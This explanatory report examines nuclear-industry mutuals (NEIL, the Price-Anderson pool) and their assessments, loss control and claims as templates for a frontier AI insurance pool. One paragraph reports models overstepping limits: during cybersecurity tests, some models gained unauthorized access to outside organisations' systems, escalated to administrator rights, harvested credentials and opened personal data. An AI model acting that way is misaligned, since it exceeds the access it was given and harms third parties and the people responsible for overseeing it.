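# Energy and nuclear industry mutuals as models for a frontier AI risk pool

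## What an industry mutual is, and why one is proposed for AI developers

An industry mutual is an insurance company owned by its customers, all of which are companies in one industry. Members pay premiums into a common fund that covers their losses. This makes a mutual one kind of risk pool, which is any arrangement in which several companies share each other's losses. Industries tend to form mutuals when they face losses so large or unfamiliar that commercial insurers will not sell them enough cover. American reactor owners set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited for this reason, as oil companies did with Oil Insurance Limited, now called Everen. Several writers have since proposed something similar for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

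### Who owns the insurer

Shareholders own many commercial insurers. They provide the capital, the insurer sells cover to outsiders, and the shareholders keep any premium left after losses and expenses. Because the owners do not need the policies themselves, the insurer can refuse to cover risks it considers unattractive.

A mutual has no outside investors to share its profits or absorb its losses. A run of years with low losses leaves a surplus, which the members can take back or leave in the fund. After a large loss the fund may run short, and many industry mutuals then have the right to charge their members an extra payment, called an assessment (a retrospective premium in nuclear insurance, and a call in shipowners' clubs). Members of these mutuals therefore don't know the full price of their cover in advance, as ordinary policyholders do.

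A captive is an insurer whose sole owner is the company it insures. The company funds it with money kept separate from its general accounts. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for internet-era liabilities such as cyber and social media claims, according to Financial Times text reposted in Briefly's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. One substantial claim can drain an underfunded captive. A captive spreads a company's losses over its good and bad years but draws only on that company's money. In a mutual, several companies pool their money, and each helps pay for the others' accidents.

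### The path of a loss

In an invented example, ten companies of equal size form a mutual, and their premiums build a fund of $200 million over several years. Under each policy, the member bears the first $20 million of a loss alone (the retention), and the mutual pays at most $500 million for one event (the limit). The mutual also buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, to cover the next $150 million after the fund has paid out its $200 million. Then one member, Alder, has an accident that costs $600 million.

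| Slice of the $600 million loss | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $20 million | $20 million | Alder, as its retention |
| $20 million to $220 million | $200 million | The premium fund |
| $220 million to $370 million | $150 million | Reinsurers |
| $370 million to $520 million | $150 million | All ten members by assessment, $15 million each |
| Above $520 million | $80 million | Alder, because the loss has passed the limit |

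Alder pays $115 million in all. The other nine members pay $15 million each for an accident they had no part in, and they must also help refill the fund, which was their own money. Outsiders pay only $150 million of the $600 million, and the reinsurers will probably try to recover some of that through higher prices. So a mutual mostly spreads losses among members and across years, and moves relatively little of them out of the industry.

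The pool offers its members little protection if one shared cause strikes all ten at once, which insurers call a correlated loss. If each member loses $600 million, the mutual owes each of them $500 million, or $5 billion in total. The fund and the reinsurers supply $350 million between them (assuming the reinsurance pays out only once), and the other $4.65 billion has to come from assessments of $465 million a member. Each company therefore receives only $35 million more than it pays in assessments.

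Insurance also differs by whose loss it covers. If a fire wrecks Alder's own plant, Alder claims on first-party cover, which insures a member's own losses. If the fire spreads and the neighbours sue, Alder needs third-party cover, also called liability cover, which pays what a member owes to others it has harmed. Engineers can usually estimate the cost of a wrecked plant within months, but a liability claim can take years, and a court may find that the member owes nothing. An AI developer might want first-party cover for a burnt-out data centre, but it mainly struggles to buy third-party cover.

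### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Insurance weakens a company's reason to take care, because someone else pays for part of its losses. This is called moral hazard. Suppose Alder could spend $3 million a year on a safety measure that cuts the yearly chance of the $600 million accident by one percentage point. Without insurance, the measure would save Alder $6 million a year on average, so Alder would adopt it. In the mutual, the same accident would cost Alder $135 million, including its one-tenth share of refilling the fund. The measure would then save Alder an average of $1.35 million a year, which is less than it costs, so Alder wouldn't adopt it.

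Most of the saving would instead go to the other nine members, who together would gain about $3.15 million a year if Alder adopted the measure, slightly more than it costs. This gives members a financial reason to check each other's safety practices, which is called peer monitoring whether they do it directly or through a body they own. It is the core of the argument that a pool makes its members safer. But each of the nine would gain only $350,000 a year, hardly enough to justify sending its own engineers to inspect a competitor. Mutuals therefore tend to do the job centrally through loss control, meaning standards, inspections and engineering advice that aim to prevent losses.

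Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest companies to want cover most and of the safest to leave. If five of a mutual's ten members have a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident, the other five have a 3 percent chance, and the mutual charges everyone for the 2 percent average, the safer five pay double what their own risk warrants. If they leave, the average risk rises to 3 percent and the premium has to rise too. A mutual can respond by working out which members are careful and charging them less. It can also discourage members from leaving by charging those who do a withdrawal premium toward losses the pool has already suffered.

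Both problems get worse when the insurer cannot see what its customers are doing. This is normal for AI, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Insurers do not know which models a business runs or how it governs them, and they cannot tell whether the safeguards it describes exist.

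### What AI developers can buy today

The most widely repeated figure for an AI developer's insurance comes from the Financial Times, which reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025), another person told the newspaper that the true figure was significantly lower, but everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential multibillion-dollar claims. The $300 million is best read as an upper limit, and the figure is now more than a year old.

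Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, told the Financial Times that insurers lack enough capacity (the amount they are willing to put at risk) for companies that build AI models. Asianet Newsable quoted his explanation that insurers cannot afford a mistake that turns into a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Thousands of businesses run the same few models, so one fault could harm many of them at once. CSIS compares the result to terrorism or a pandemic rather than to ordinary accidents.

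OpenAI responded by discussing whether to set up a captive insurer to cover its own losses. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* put the investor money it could draw on at roughly $60 billion. Anthropic had already agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, five times the most that OpenAI is reported to hold in insurance cover. In May 2026 it was still unclear how much of the settlement came from Anthropic's own funds, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026). Anthropic later disclosed that its insurance had not paid the full amount, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

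In the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the scale of harm an AI incident could cause (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warned that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies that build frontier models might well supply the expertise, but it is much less clear whether they could supply the capacity.

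Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investors who might sue later, so it is unclear how much weight Anthropic's warning about insurance should carry. The risk factors ran to more than 90 pages, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called them the wildest in the history of such filings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), complained instead that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down. The insurance warning is at least more specific than most of the list, and it fits what Kalinich had said a year earlier.

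Anthropic also disclosed incidents that show how third-party claims might begin. Mills reported that four of the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. The company has also taken on liabilities by contract, and Sellers noted that these include uncapped indemnities, which are promises to bear another party's losses with no upper limit.

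An obvious objection to a pool is that companies this rich do not need one. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's money on hand at about $131 billion before the share sale, more than 400 times OpenAI's reported cover of $300 million. On November 20 Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. Anthropic's own proceeds were probably smaller, because existing stockholders had planned to sell alongside the company. A pool would need limits in the billions to make a noticeable difference to such a member.

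The objection has some force, but Anthropic's cash on hand is not set aside for victims. The company has promised most of its money elsewhere, several times over. Mills puts its computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. A catastrophe would also probably frighten off customers and lenders just as claims began to arrive.

### Insurers write AI out of ordinary policies

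Developers are short of cover for their largest risks, and their customers may soon be short of it for everyday risks too. Most businesses hold general liability policies written before generative AI spread, and CSIS notes that lawyers and insurers generally take those policies to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional amendments that remove this cover. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* lists them as CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08.

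Verisk defines generative AI broadly, as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video or code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a notice from Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents. The definition covers both a customer-service chatbot and an agent that rewrites a bank's software.

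The Information reported in April 2026 that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI damage, and CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for such exclusions during the year. Approval allows an insurer to exclude AI but doesn't require it to. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that, as of July, insurers were still deciding how broad to make the exclusions, and nobody would know how widely they applied until policies came up for renewal. The exclusions may also be difficult to enforce because, as EconoFact points out, it can be hard to prove whether AI played a part in a cyberattack.

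Some insurers, however, are moving to cover AI risks. CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. Beazley asks customers how they govern AI before covering them. These products are small, though, and CSIS puts the top limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

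The exclusions may affect developers indirectly, because a business that has lost its own AI cover has more reason to demand an indemnity from the company that built the model, or to sue it. CSIS, however, describes developers capping their liability by contract, which leaves their customers with the rest of the loss. Anthropic's uncapped indemnities suggest that developers do not always secure such caps.

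### What US law makes developers pay

A pool's third-party cover pays only what a member legally owes, and in late 2026 it is unclear what US law makes an AI developer owe. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. But there are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent does damage, or on how careful its developer must be, and a model's behaviour depends on the user as well as on the company that trained it. The early cases settle little. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded the victims more than $240 million. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, have sued OpenAI over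 the product's design. EconoFact notes that Anthropic's copyright settlement left the underlying legal question open. If courts hold users liable for most AI harm, a developers' pool will have few third-party claims to pay.

### What a mutual could fix

Insurers use the nine criteria of the Berliner framework to decide whether a risk is insurable. According to CSIS, generative AI fails three of them outright: the largest possible loss is too big, the frequency of losses is unknown, and the insurer knows too little about the customer. A mutual can partly ease the last two problems. Developers understand each other's technology better than an outside underwriter does, provided they are willing to show it to each other. A mutual that bills its members after a loss also has less need to predict how often losses will occur.

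A mutual may not be able to cover the largest losses. Its assessments can raise only as much as the members own, and Anthropic warned of harm beyond the capacity of the entire insurance industry. The older mutuals have decades of rules and payments to study. Before anyone copies them for AI, it needs to be established whether such a pool can pay after a catastrophe and whether belonging to it makes the members any safer.

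## Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited: property and outage cover for reactor owners

American reactor owners insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that pays for damage to a member's own site and for the cost of long shutdowns. The rating agency AM Best reported in June 2026 that NEIL underwrites essentially all the property insurance of US nuclear utilities. NEIL does not compensate members of the public harmed by an accident. For that, reactor owners buy separate liability insurance and take part in another pool under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act. AI developers mainly lack third-party cover, so NEIL is an imperfect model for them, but its rules for billing, inspecting and disciplining members are public in unusual detail.

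### Three Mile Island's clean-up bill

NEIL's history goes back to 1973, when electric utilities founded Nuclear Mutual Limited in Bermuda as an alternative to the commercial nuclear insurance market. Ripsom (2004), then NEIL's general counsel, gave this account to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, in *Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited Request for Generic Determinations*. Nuclear Mutual sold only primary property insurance, the layer that starts paying once a loss exceeds the member's retention.

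In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The clean-up took more than a decade and cost about $1 billion, but the plant's owner had only $300 million of property insurance. The owner also had to buy electricity from other producers while the plant stood idle.

Many of Nuclear Mutual's members founded NEIL in 1980 in response. Its first policies covered the extra expense after an accident, and in 1981 it added excess property policies, which take over once a loss uses up the primary policy. By 1984 the two mutuals together offered property limits of more than $1 billion, roughly the size of the Three Mile Island bill. They moved their operations to Wilmington, Delaware, in 1988 and merged under NEIL's name in 1997.

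NEIL is still legally a Bermuda company, and Delaware licenses it as an industrial captive, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Nuclear Electric Elects Ripsom CEO* (2006). This arrangement frees it from insurance regulation in the states where the reactors stand, but it also means that no American guaranty fund (a state scheme that pays the customers of failed insurers) protects its policyholders, so members can rely only on each other if NEIL runs out of money. The first page of the 2014 policy for the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant near the Gulf coast, warns of this. The plant has to send the NRC evidence of its insurance, and its finance manager attached the full policy to *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Clark, 2015).

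### The federal rule on clean-up money

The NRC requires every reactor site to carry at least $1.06 billion of onsite cover. According to Constellation's *Commitments and Contingencies* note for 2025, this cover is meant to show that the owner could stabilise a damaged reactor and decontaminate the site. Vistra's *Commitments and Contingencies* note for the same year states that the proceeds must go toward making the plant safe and then decontaminating it under an NRC-approved plan, or toward closing it early, before any can be spent on repairs.

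NEIL writes this order of payment into its policies. At South Texas, once the estimated cost of the owner's safety duties after an accident passes $100 million, NEIL pays that cost before it pays for the wrecked equipment. The owner can get repair money sooner only by attesting that the money isn't needed for the safety work. This part of the policy is confusingly called "decontamination liability". The liability is the owner's legal duty to make its own site safe, and the policy excludes damages for injured people and other people's property.

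The requirement was already $1.06 billion when Ripsom wrote in 2004, so more than twenty years of inflation have reduced its real value. Owners carry more cover than required. Constellation has $1.5 billion for each site, while Vistra has $2.25 billion for nuclear accidents and $1 billion for property damage from other kinds of accident.

The rule probably also protects NEIL against adverse selection, because even the safest reactor owners must carry cover and prove to the NRC that they have it. NEIL insures almost the whole market, so owners have few other places to buy cover.

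### Who belongs, who votes and who gets the surplus

NEIL had about 70 members in 2004, including every energy company that owned or operated a commercial reactor in the United States, one Belgian utility and two Spanish utilities. A company becomes a member by taking out a policy. Some members stayed on after selling their reactors because NEIL had also begun selling members conventional insurance in 2001. Plants in Germany, Sweden and South Africa bought cover without becoming members.

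Members must also be able to pay an assessment. AM Best notes that NEIL requires them to have an investment-grade credit rating (one that marks a borrower as fairly unlikely to default) or post collateral. Under the South Texas policy, NEIL's board can at any time demand assurance that a member can pay. The member then has 20 business days to supply a letter of credit, a financial guarantee, special insurance against the assessment, or a cash deposit of up to the maximum assessment.

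Only members vote for directors, and each member appoints one representative to vote at general meetings. Three committees of members advise the board on engineering, insurance and legal questions. If NEIL winds up, members share any remaining assets. The bye-laws bind all members, but changes to them cannot raise the premium or assessment in a policy a member has already signed.

In good years the board returns surplus to members. Constellation recorded distributions of $59 million for 2023 and $44 million for 2024, and estimated $114 million for 2025. It books them as a reduction in operating costs. NEIL can suspend distributions when claims are heavy, so a member may pay for another company's accident through lower distributions, without receiving a bill.

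### What the policies pay

NEIL sells property cover in two layers. In 2004 the primary policy paid up to $500 million per site and the excess policy another $2.25 billion. By 2014 the primary policy alone covered the South Texas plant for up to $1.5 billion per accident. The plant bore the first $2.5 million of an ordinary loss. For windstorms, floods and earthquakes it bore the first $10 million, and more for larger losses, up to a maximum of $59 million. Vistra now bears the first $10 million of a loss at most of its sites and the first $20 million at its Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

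The South Texas policy defines an accident as a sudden and unforeseeable event, which excludes any condition that develops over time. NEIL does not pay for corrosion, metal fatigue or wear, or for correcting a faulty design, but it does pay if one of these causes a separate accident.

When an accident permanently closes a reactor, repair cost is no longer a useful measure of the loss, so the member may claim the reactor's "functional value" instead if the damage exceeds $500 million and meets certain other conditions. NEIL calculates this value by multiplying 85 percent of the government's estimated cost per kilowatt of a new nuclear plant by the reactor's capacity and by the fraction of its licensed life that remains. For example, suppose a hypothetical 1,000-megawatt reactor has 15 years left of a possible 60 and new plants cost $6,000 per kilowatt. Its capacity would be valued at $5.1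 billion, and its functional value would be a quarter of that, or $1.275 billion. NEIL would generally pay no more than $350 million of this a year for the first five years, so the owner would not receive the full amount until the fourth year. The delay is hard on the owner, but it gives a small insurer time to sell investments or bill its members.

Outage policies help pay for replacement electricity once covered damage has kept a reactor shut for more than twelve weeks. Vistra gives the current terms for its four plants.

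| Outage cover per reactor | Comanche Peak, Beaver Valley and Perry | Davis-Besse |
|---|---|---|
| First 52 weeks of payment | Up to $4.5 million a week | Up to $2.5 million a week |
| After that, if the accident was not nuclear | Up to $2.7 million a week for 21 weeks | Up to $1.5 million a week for 52 weeks |
| After that, if the accident was nuclear | Up to $3.6 million a week for 71 weeks | Up to $2 million a week for 110 weeks |
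| Most it can pay, non-nuclear | $291 million | $208 million |
| Most it can pay, nuclear | $490 million | $350 million |

The owner of a Comanche Peak reactor that stayed shut for a year would collect 40 weeks of payments, or about $180 million. If one accident closes both reactors at a two-reactor plant, the payment for each falls to 80 percent of the usual amount.

### One event, several sites

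NEIL manages much of the risk of correlated losses by limiting its cover for them. Under the South Texas policy, when a single flood, earthquake or windstorm damages several insured sites, NEIL's total liability under all the primary policies involved is capped at the highest limit in any one of them, and the sites share that amount in proportion to their losses. Ignoring retentions, if one hurricane did $1 billion of damage at each of two sites with $1.5 billion limits, each would receive $750 million. If the hurricane had hit only one of them, that site would have received the full $1 billion. The same cap applies to accidents that involve radioactive contamination.

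NEIL caps its payments for terrorism separately. Under the 2014 terms, it pays at most $3.24 billion, plus whatever it recovers from reinsurers and other sources, for all terrorism damage across its nuclear policies within twelve months of the first loss. The cap is lower if nobody has claimed decontamination expenses. Constellation still reports a maximum of $3.2 billion for such losses. The 2014 figure equals one full property loss plus one full outage at the limits Ripsom gave in 2004, so members hit by a coordinated attack on several plants would share roughly what a single plant could once have claimed. These clauses protect NEIL's solvency by leaving the members that suffered the damage to bear the excess.

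### Working out an assessment

South Texas paid a premium of $4,785,000 for its primary policy in the year from April 1, 2014. That is about a third of one percent of the $1.5 billion limit, and at that rate the plant would need more than 300 years to pay for one full loss. The policy therefore also gives NEIL a right to bill the plant afterwards. The bill is a multiple of the premium, and the highest multiple the board may use is 10:

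$4,785,000 × 10 = $47,850,000

The most South Texas could owe for that year under that policy, premium and assessment together, was thus $52,635,000. (Its other NEIL policies were separate obligations.)

The board does not have to use the full multiple. It may ask only for what it needs to cover losses from the policy year of the accident, and it must bill all members insured that year in proportion to their premiums. Ripsom told the NRC that NEIL cannot assess only one company. If members paid $200 million in premiums for the year and claims left NEIL $600 million short, the board would set the multiple at 3, and South Texas would owe $14,355,000 within 20 business days.

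If some members fail to pay, NEIL can charge the others more without first suing the defaulters. If companies that had paid a fifth of the premiums defaulted in this example, the same $600 million would be spread over the remaining $160 million of premiums. The multiple would rise to 3.75, and South Texas would owe about $17.9 million. Members therefore cover each other's defaults, but only up to the maximum of ten times their own premium. A defaulter that still hasn't paid 15 days after a formal notice loses its policy.

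A member may cancel at any time and get back the unused part of its premium, and the policy sets no withdrawal premium. But NEIL can still bill a former member for assessments on its old policy years, up to six years after each one ended. South Texas remained exposed to an assessment for its 2014 policy until April 2021. The obligation continues even if NEIL has suspended the plant's cover or refused a claim because the member lied.

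AM Best and Constellation both report that NEIL has never used this power, and Constellation's account goes back to 1973. The most Constellation could have to pay is now about $297 million a year, which is more than the roughly $217 million it received in distributions over the last three years. No one knows yet whether 70 companies would all pay their share within a month of a nuclear accident, when regulators might be ordering their own reactors to shut. The credit checks make payment more likely, but a company's rating can fall quickly after a disaster in its industry.

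NEIL has not used its right to raise extra money from members, but that right still counts toward its financial strength. It aims to hold enough to survive two full-limit losses. In 2003, two full property losses would have cost $5.5 billion. NEIL had a surplus of $3.22 billion and $1 billion of reinsurance for losses above $1 billion, so it would have fallen short even if the reinsurers had paid out twice. The $1.7 billion it could raise from members would have covered the shortfall.

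### Loss control

NEIL's Loss Control Standards set out procedures and technical requirements that aim to reduce the chance of a loss. Some are advisory. Others, which NEIL labels SHALL requirements, are the minimum a property must meet to be insurable, and every member promises in its policy to comply with them.

NEIL may send evaluators to inspect the site at any reasonable time. In 2025, AM Best described the staff as a specialised department with a panel of employed and contract nuclear engineers. They inspect for NEIL's purposes only. The policy disclaims any promise to the member or anyone else that the plant is safe, and it leaves the plant's owners responsible for correcting problems.

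When NEIL learns that a member has broken a SHALL requirement or failed to make an agreed repair, it can send a notification letter. The letter states the exact increases in premium and retention, using schedules that NEIL's board has approved. The increases normally start on the 31st day after the letter. For a letter sent on June 1, the new terms would apply from July 2, and the extra premium would be due by July 11. The increases last until NEIL formally removes them, when the member gets a partial refund. The extra premium also raises the member's share of any assessment, but not its maximum.

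A member that disagrees can ask for a variance, which is permission to depart from the standard. NEIL holds off the increases while it considers the request. If NEIL refuses, the increases apply from their original start date, so the higher retention applies even to an accident that happened during the review.

An owner can also leave a hazard in place and give up the cover for it. South Texas seems to have done this on a small scale. An endorsement to its 2014 policy removes fire cover from trailers and sheds that do not meet the SHALL requirements, and from a list of minor buildings that includes a laboratory, an oil store and a maintenance paint shop. This is sensible for a shed, but it also shows that the standards protect NEIL's money first, since an owner willing to bear a loss can sometimes choose not to prevent it.

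If a breach is more serious, NEIL may suspend cover. The suspension applies only to the property that the broken requirement concerns and the damage that compliance would have prevented or reduced, and the member can still collect if it proves that the breach was unrelated to the accident. If conditions are dangerous, a NEIL representative can ask the plant to take equipment out of service without delay. If the plant refuses, NEIL can suspend the relevant cover immediately, by email if necessary. It may also suspend cover for a site when the NRC orders a reactor there to shut down or withdraws its licence. Separate clauses tie a member's premium and policy to its standing with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's peer-review body.

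In principle, this is a strong answer to moral hazard. The insurer can inspect the plant, it has a penalty for each failure, and a member that loses its cover must keep paying for other members' accidents. It is harder to tell whether the arrangement has made reactors safer. AM Best calls the loss prevention department effective, but it is assessing NEIL's finances and doesn't compare accident rates. The NRC regulates the same plants, so a good safety record could owe as much to its inspectors as to NEIL's. NEIL also has discretion over almost every sanction, and the board that approves the penalties is elected by members who could themselves be penalised next.

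### How NEIL has handled large claims

Crystal River 3 in Florida was the biggest test of NEIL's willingness to pay. In 2009, workers cut through the wall of the reactor's containment building to replace its steam generators, and layers of concrete separated inside the wall. More concrete separated in 2011 during the repair. NEIL and the plant's owner disagreed about how far the policies covered the later damage and went to mediation. In February 2013 Duke Energy, which had by then acquired the owner, announced that it would close the plant permanently and accept a settlement. NEIL agreed to pay $530 million on top of the $305 million it had already paid, for a total of $835 million.

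In January 2012 a tube leaked in a nearly new steam generator at San Onofre in California, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes. Southern California Edison retired both reactors in 2013, and in 2015 NEIL settled the owners' claims for $400 million. The policy for another plant, South Texas, helps explain why such a claim would end in negotiation. It excludes wear, fretting (damage from parts rubbing together) and the cost of correcting a bad design, and an insurer could plausibly apply all three exclusions to a worn-out tube.

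Physical accidents with an obvious date are simpler. In March 2013 a contractor's lifting equipment collapsed at Arkansas Nuclear One while moving a generator part, killing an ironworker, injuring several others and damaging the turbine building. Entergy's *Commitments Contingencies* note put the cost of restoring the site at about $95 million. NEIL paid $50 million of it the following year, and Entergy also took legal action to recover its losses.

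NEIL paid the two big settlements, which came to more than $1.2 billion, without an assessment. But they show that a member can't count on prompt or full payment just because it owns part of the insurer. Every dollar that NEIL pays one member comes out of the others' surplus, so it has reason to contest a doubtful claim, and its dispute rules reflect this. They require arbitrators to be fair to both sides, and they drop the usual legal principle that an unclear clause counts against the party that drafted it. The member can first insist on a "senior peer review", in which (usually) five employees of other member companies hear both sides and give a non-binding written opinion. If the dispute continues, arbitrators in New York make a final decision, which other members can read with any trade secrets removed.

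A mutual can also change its terms. The 2014 South Texas policy pays no more than $50 million for most property damage arising from a major replacement project, the first listed being steam generator replacement. The cap does not apply to damage from natural hazards or to the cost of the owner's safety duties. Whether or not Crystal River prompted the clause, an owner who had a similar accident would collect far less under that primary policy than Duke received.

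### Capital and recent results

NEIL's assets have grown from the $3.70 billion that Ripsom reported in 2003 to $5.32 billion, according to Weiss Ratings. In June 2026 AM Best affirmed NEIL's financial strength rating of A (Excellent) and raised the outlook from stable to positive. AM Best put NEIL's balance sheet in its strongest category but called its operating performance marginal.

Weiss Ratings' *Nuclear Electric Ins Ltd* (2026) is less favourable, giving NEIL a B and listing operating losses in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025, with negative cash flow in 2025. AM Best, by contrast, finds positive underwriting results in most years. Both can probably be right, because AM Best measures results before NEIL pays distributions to its members. A mutual that returns money to its owners can look unprofitable when it is only charging them less. Distributions don't explain all the losses, though, because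 AM Best also reports an underwriting loss in 2024, which it attributes mostly to wildfires. NEIL was presumably exposed to the wildfires through the other insurance it sells to energy companies.

Weiss also considers NEIL's largest single exposure excessive, at 43.1 percent of its capital. Two losses of that size would use up about 86 percent. This fits NEIL's aim of surviving two full-limit losses, and NEIL could still bill its members, but very little capital would remain for a third. More than half of NEIL's investments are in common stock, so a market crash would also shrink its capital.

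Some of the loss would fall outside the industry. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool that sells reactor operators their liability cover, also reinsures NEIL's excess property programme for the whole US reactor fleet, according to ANI's *Insurance* page. In 2004, NEIL did not reinsure its outage policies.

The deeper weakness is that NEIL has so few customers. AM Best (2024) noted that it relies on one market and two main products, but considered this normal for a single-industry mutual. In 2025, AM Best said that events that could lead to a downgrade include an extreme loss, an oversized payment to members, and members leaving.

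## The Price-Anderson pool: reactor owners paying for each other's accidents

When an American reactor harms people or property beyond its site, two layers of third-party cover pay for the damage. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of commercial insurers, provides up to $500 million for each site. If that is not enough, every owner of a large reactor must pay an assessment, whichever reactor had the accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, requires both layers. Several writers have proposed copying the assessment layer for AI developers.

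### From a federal promise to a shared bill

In the mid-1950s, companies planning reactors began asking insurers for liability limits of $50 million to $100 million. A $10 million policy was then a major undertaking. In *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard* (1959), Butler guessed that insurers worldwide could have offered at most $20 million for any one risk. American insurers responded in 1956 by forming two pools, the predecessors of ANI. The larger one invited every shareholder-owned liability insurer in a standard directory and accepted any that would risk at least $25,000 on each reactor. By 1959 the two pools together had 246 members and could offer $60 million.

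Members had to send all their reactor business through the pools. Earlier American pools had let insurers choose which risks to hand over, and Butler recalls that those pools lost money. Insurers had used them for the risks they did not want to keep, which is adverse selection by insurers.

Sixty million dollars was still far too little for the worst case. A 1957 government study estimated that the meltdown of a large reactor could kill as many as 3,400 people and cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Congress therefore promised up to $500 million of federal money on top of the insurance and capped everyone's liability at the combined $560 million.

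In 1975 Congress began to replace the federal money with money from reactor owners. Each owner would owe up to $5 million per reactor after a large accident, and the federal share would shrink as the industry's share grew. The NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982. Eighty assessments of $5 million came to $400 million, and the insurance pools by then offered $160 million, so the industry could cover the full $560 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report the NRC commissioned for Congress, dates the effective end of the federal guarantee for large operating reactors to November 1982.

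### What each reactor owes today

A reactor owner can now owe at most about $158 million per reactor for one accident, plus a 5 percent surcharge if the damage exceeds what the two layers of coverage would otherwise pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the industry-wide figures.

| Source of money for one accident | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| ANI policy for the site | One policy | $500 million |
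| Assessments | $158.0 million × 95 reactors | $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge | $7.9 million × 95 reactors | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

The count of 95 comes from the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a 2025 fact sheet. The 95 are 94 operating reactors and San Onofre 1, a closed Californian reactor that the NRC lists as still taking part. ANI says that only operating reactors participate, which would make the total about $16.1 billion.

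A full assessment would take nearly seven years to collect, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year for one accident. That cap limits the whole industry's contribution to about $2.3 billion a year. It protects owners from a sudden bill, but the Congressional Research Service points out that it could also delay payments to the public.

Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage. ANI pays $500 million, and reactor owners pay the other $4.5 billion over two years, at $47.4 million for each of the 95 reactors. A company whose only reactor caused the accident owes the same amount as a company whose only reactor has a perfect safety record. A company with ten reactors owes $474 million, even if none of them has ever had a serious fault.

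The NRC raises the assessment for inflation every five years, most recently in 2023, but the size of the fund also depends on the number of reactors in the pool, which fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020. At current rates, each closure removes about $166 million from the money available after an accident.

### How the master policy collects the money

ANI administers the assessments under a single master policy, which each reactor joins through a certificate. The NRC is the policy's custodian, and its rules include a 1977 specimen, *§ 140.109 Appendix I* of the Code of Federal Regulations. The specimen's dollar amounts are long out of date, but it sets out the procedure in detail.

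Before calling on the owners for money, the insurers estimate the total damages and the costs of investigating and defending claims, then subtract what the site's ordinary ANI liability policy has paid or is likely to pay. The owners owe the remainder, called an "excess loss". Because this estimate includes likely payments, the insurers can bill owners before the ANI policy is exhausted.

The insurers divide the excess loss among the reactors in proportion to their maximum assessments. Because the maximums are now equal, each of the 95 reactors owes one ninety-fifth. The insurers bill the owners in writing and must allow at least 60 days for payment. They review their estimate of the excess loss at least once a year, billing the owners again if it has risen and refunding them if it has fallen. They must keep the money separate from their other assets until they spend it on claims, and any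 investment income belongs to the owners.

When an owner joins, it signs a bond promising to pay every assessment, with interest if late, and to reimburse the insurers for any losses and legal fees its default causes. A sworn copy of the bill counts as initial evidence of the debt, which should make the debt easier to enforce in court. But no bank or other guarantor backs the bond, and the policy requires no collateral. A separate NRC rule covers how owners prove they can pay.

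An owner that misses the deadline owes interest at three percentage points above the average yield on utility bonds. The insurers can also cancel the reactor's certificate on 30 days' notice, with a copy to the NRC. The owner would still owe the debt after cancellation. Losing the cover is probably a stronger threat than the interest, because the law requires it for an operating reactor.

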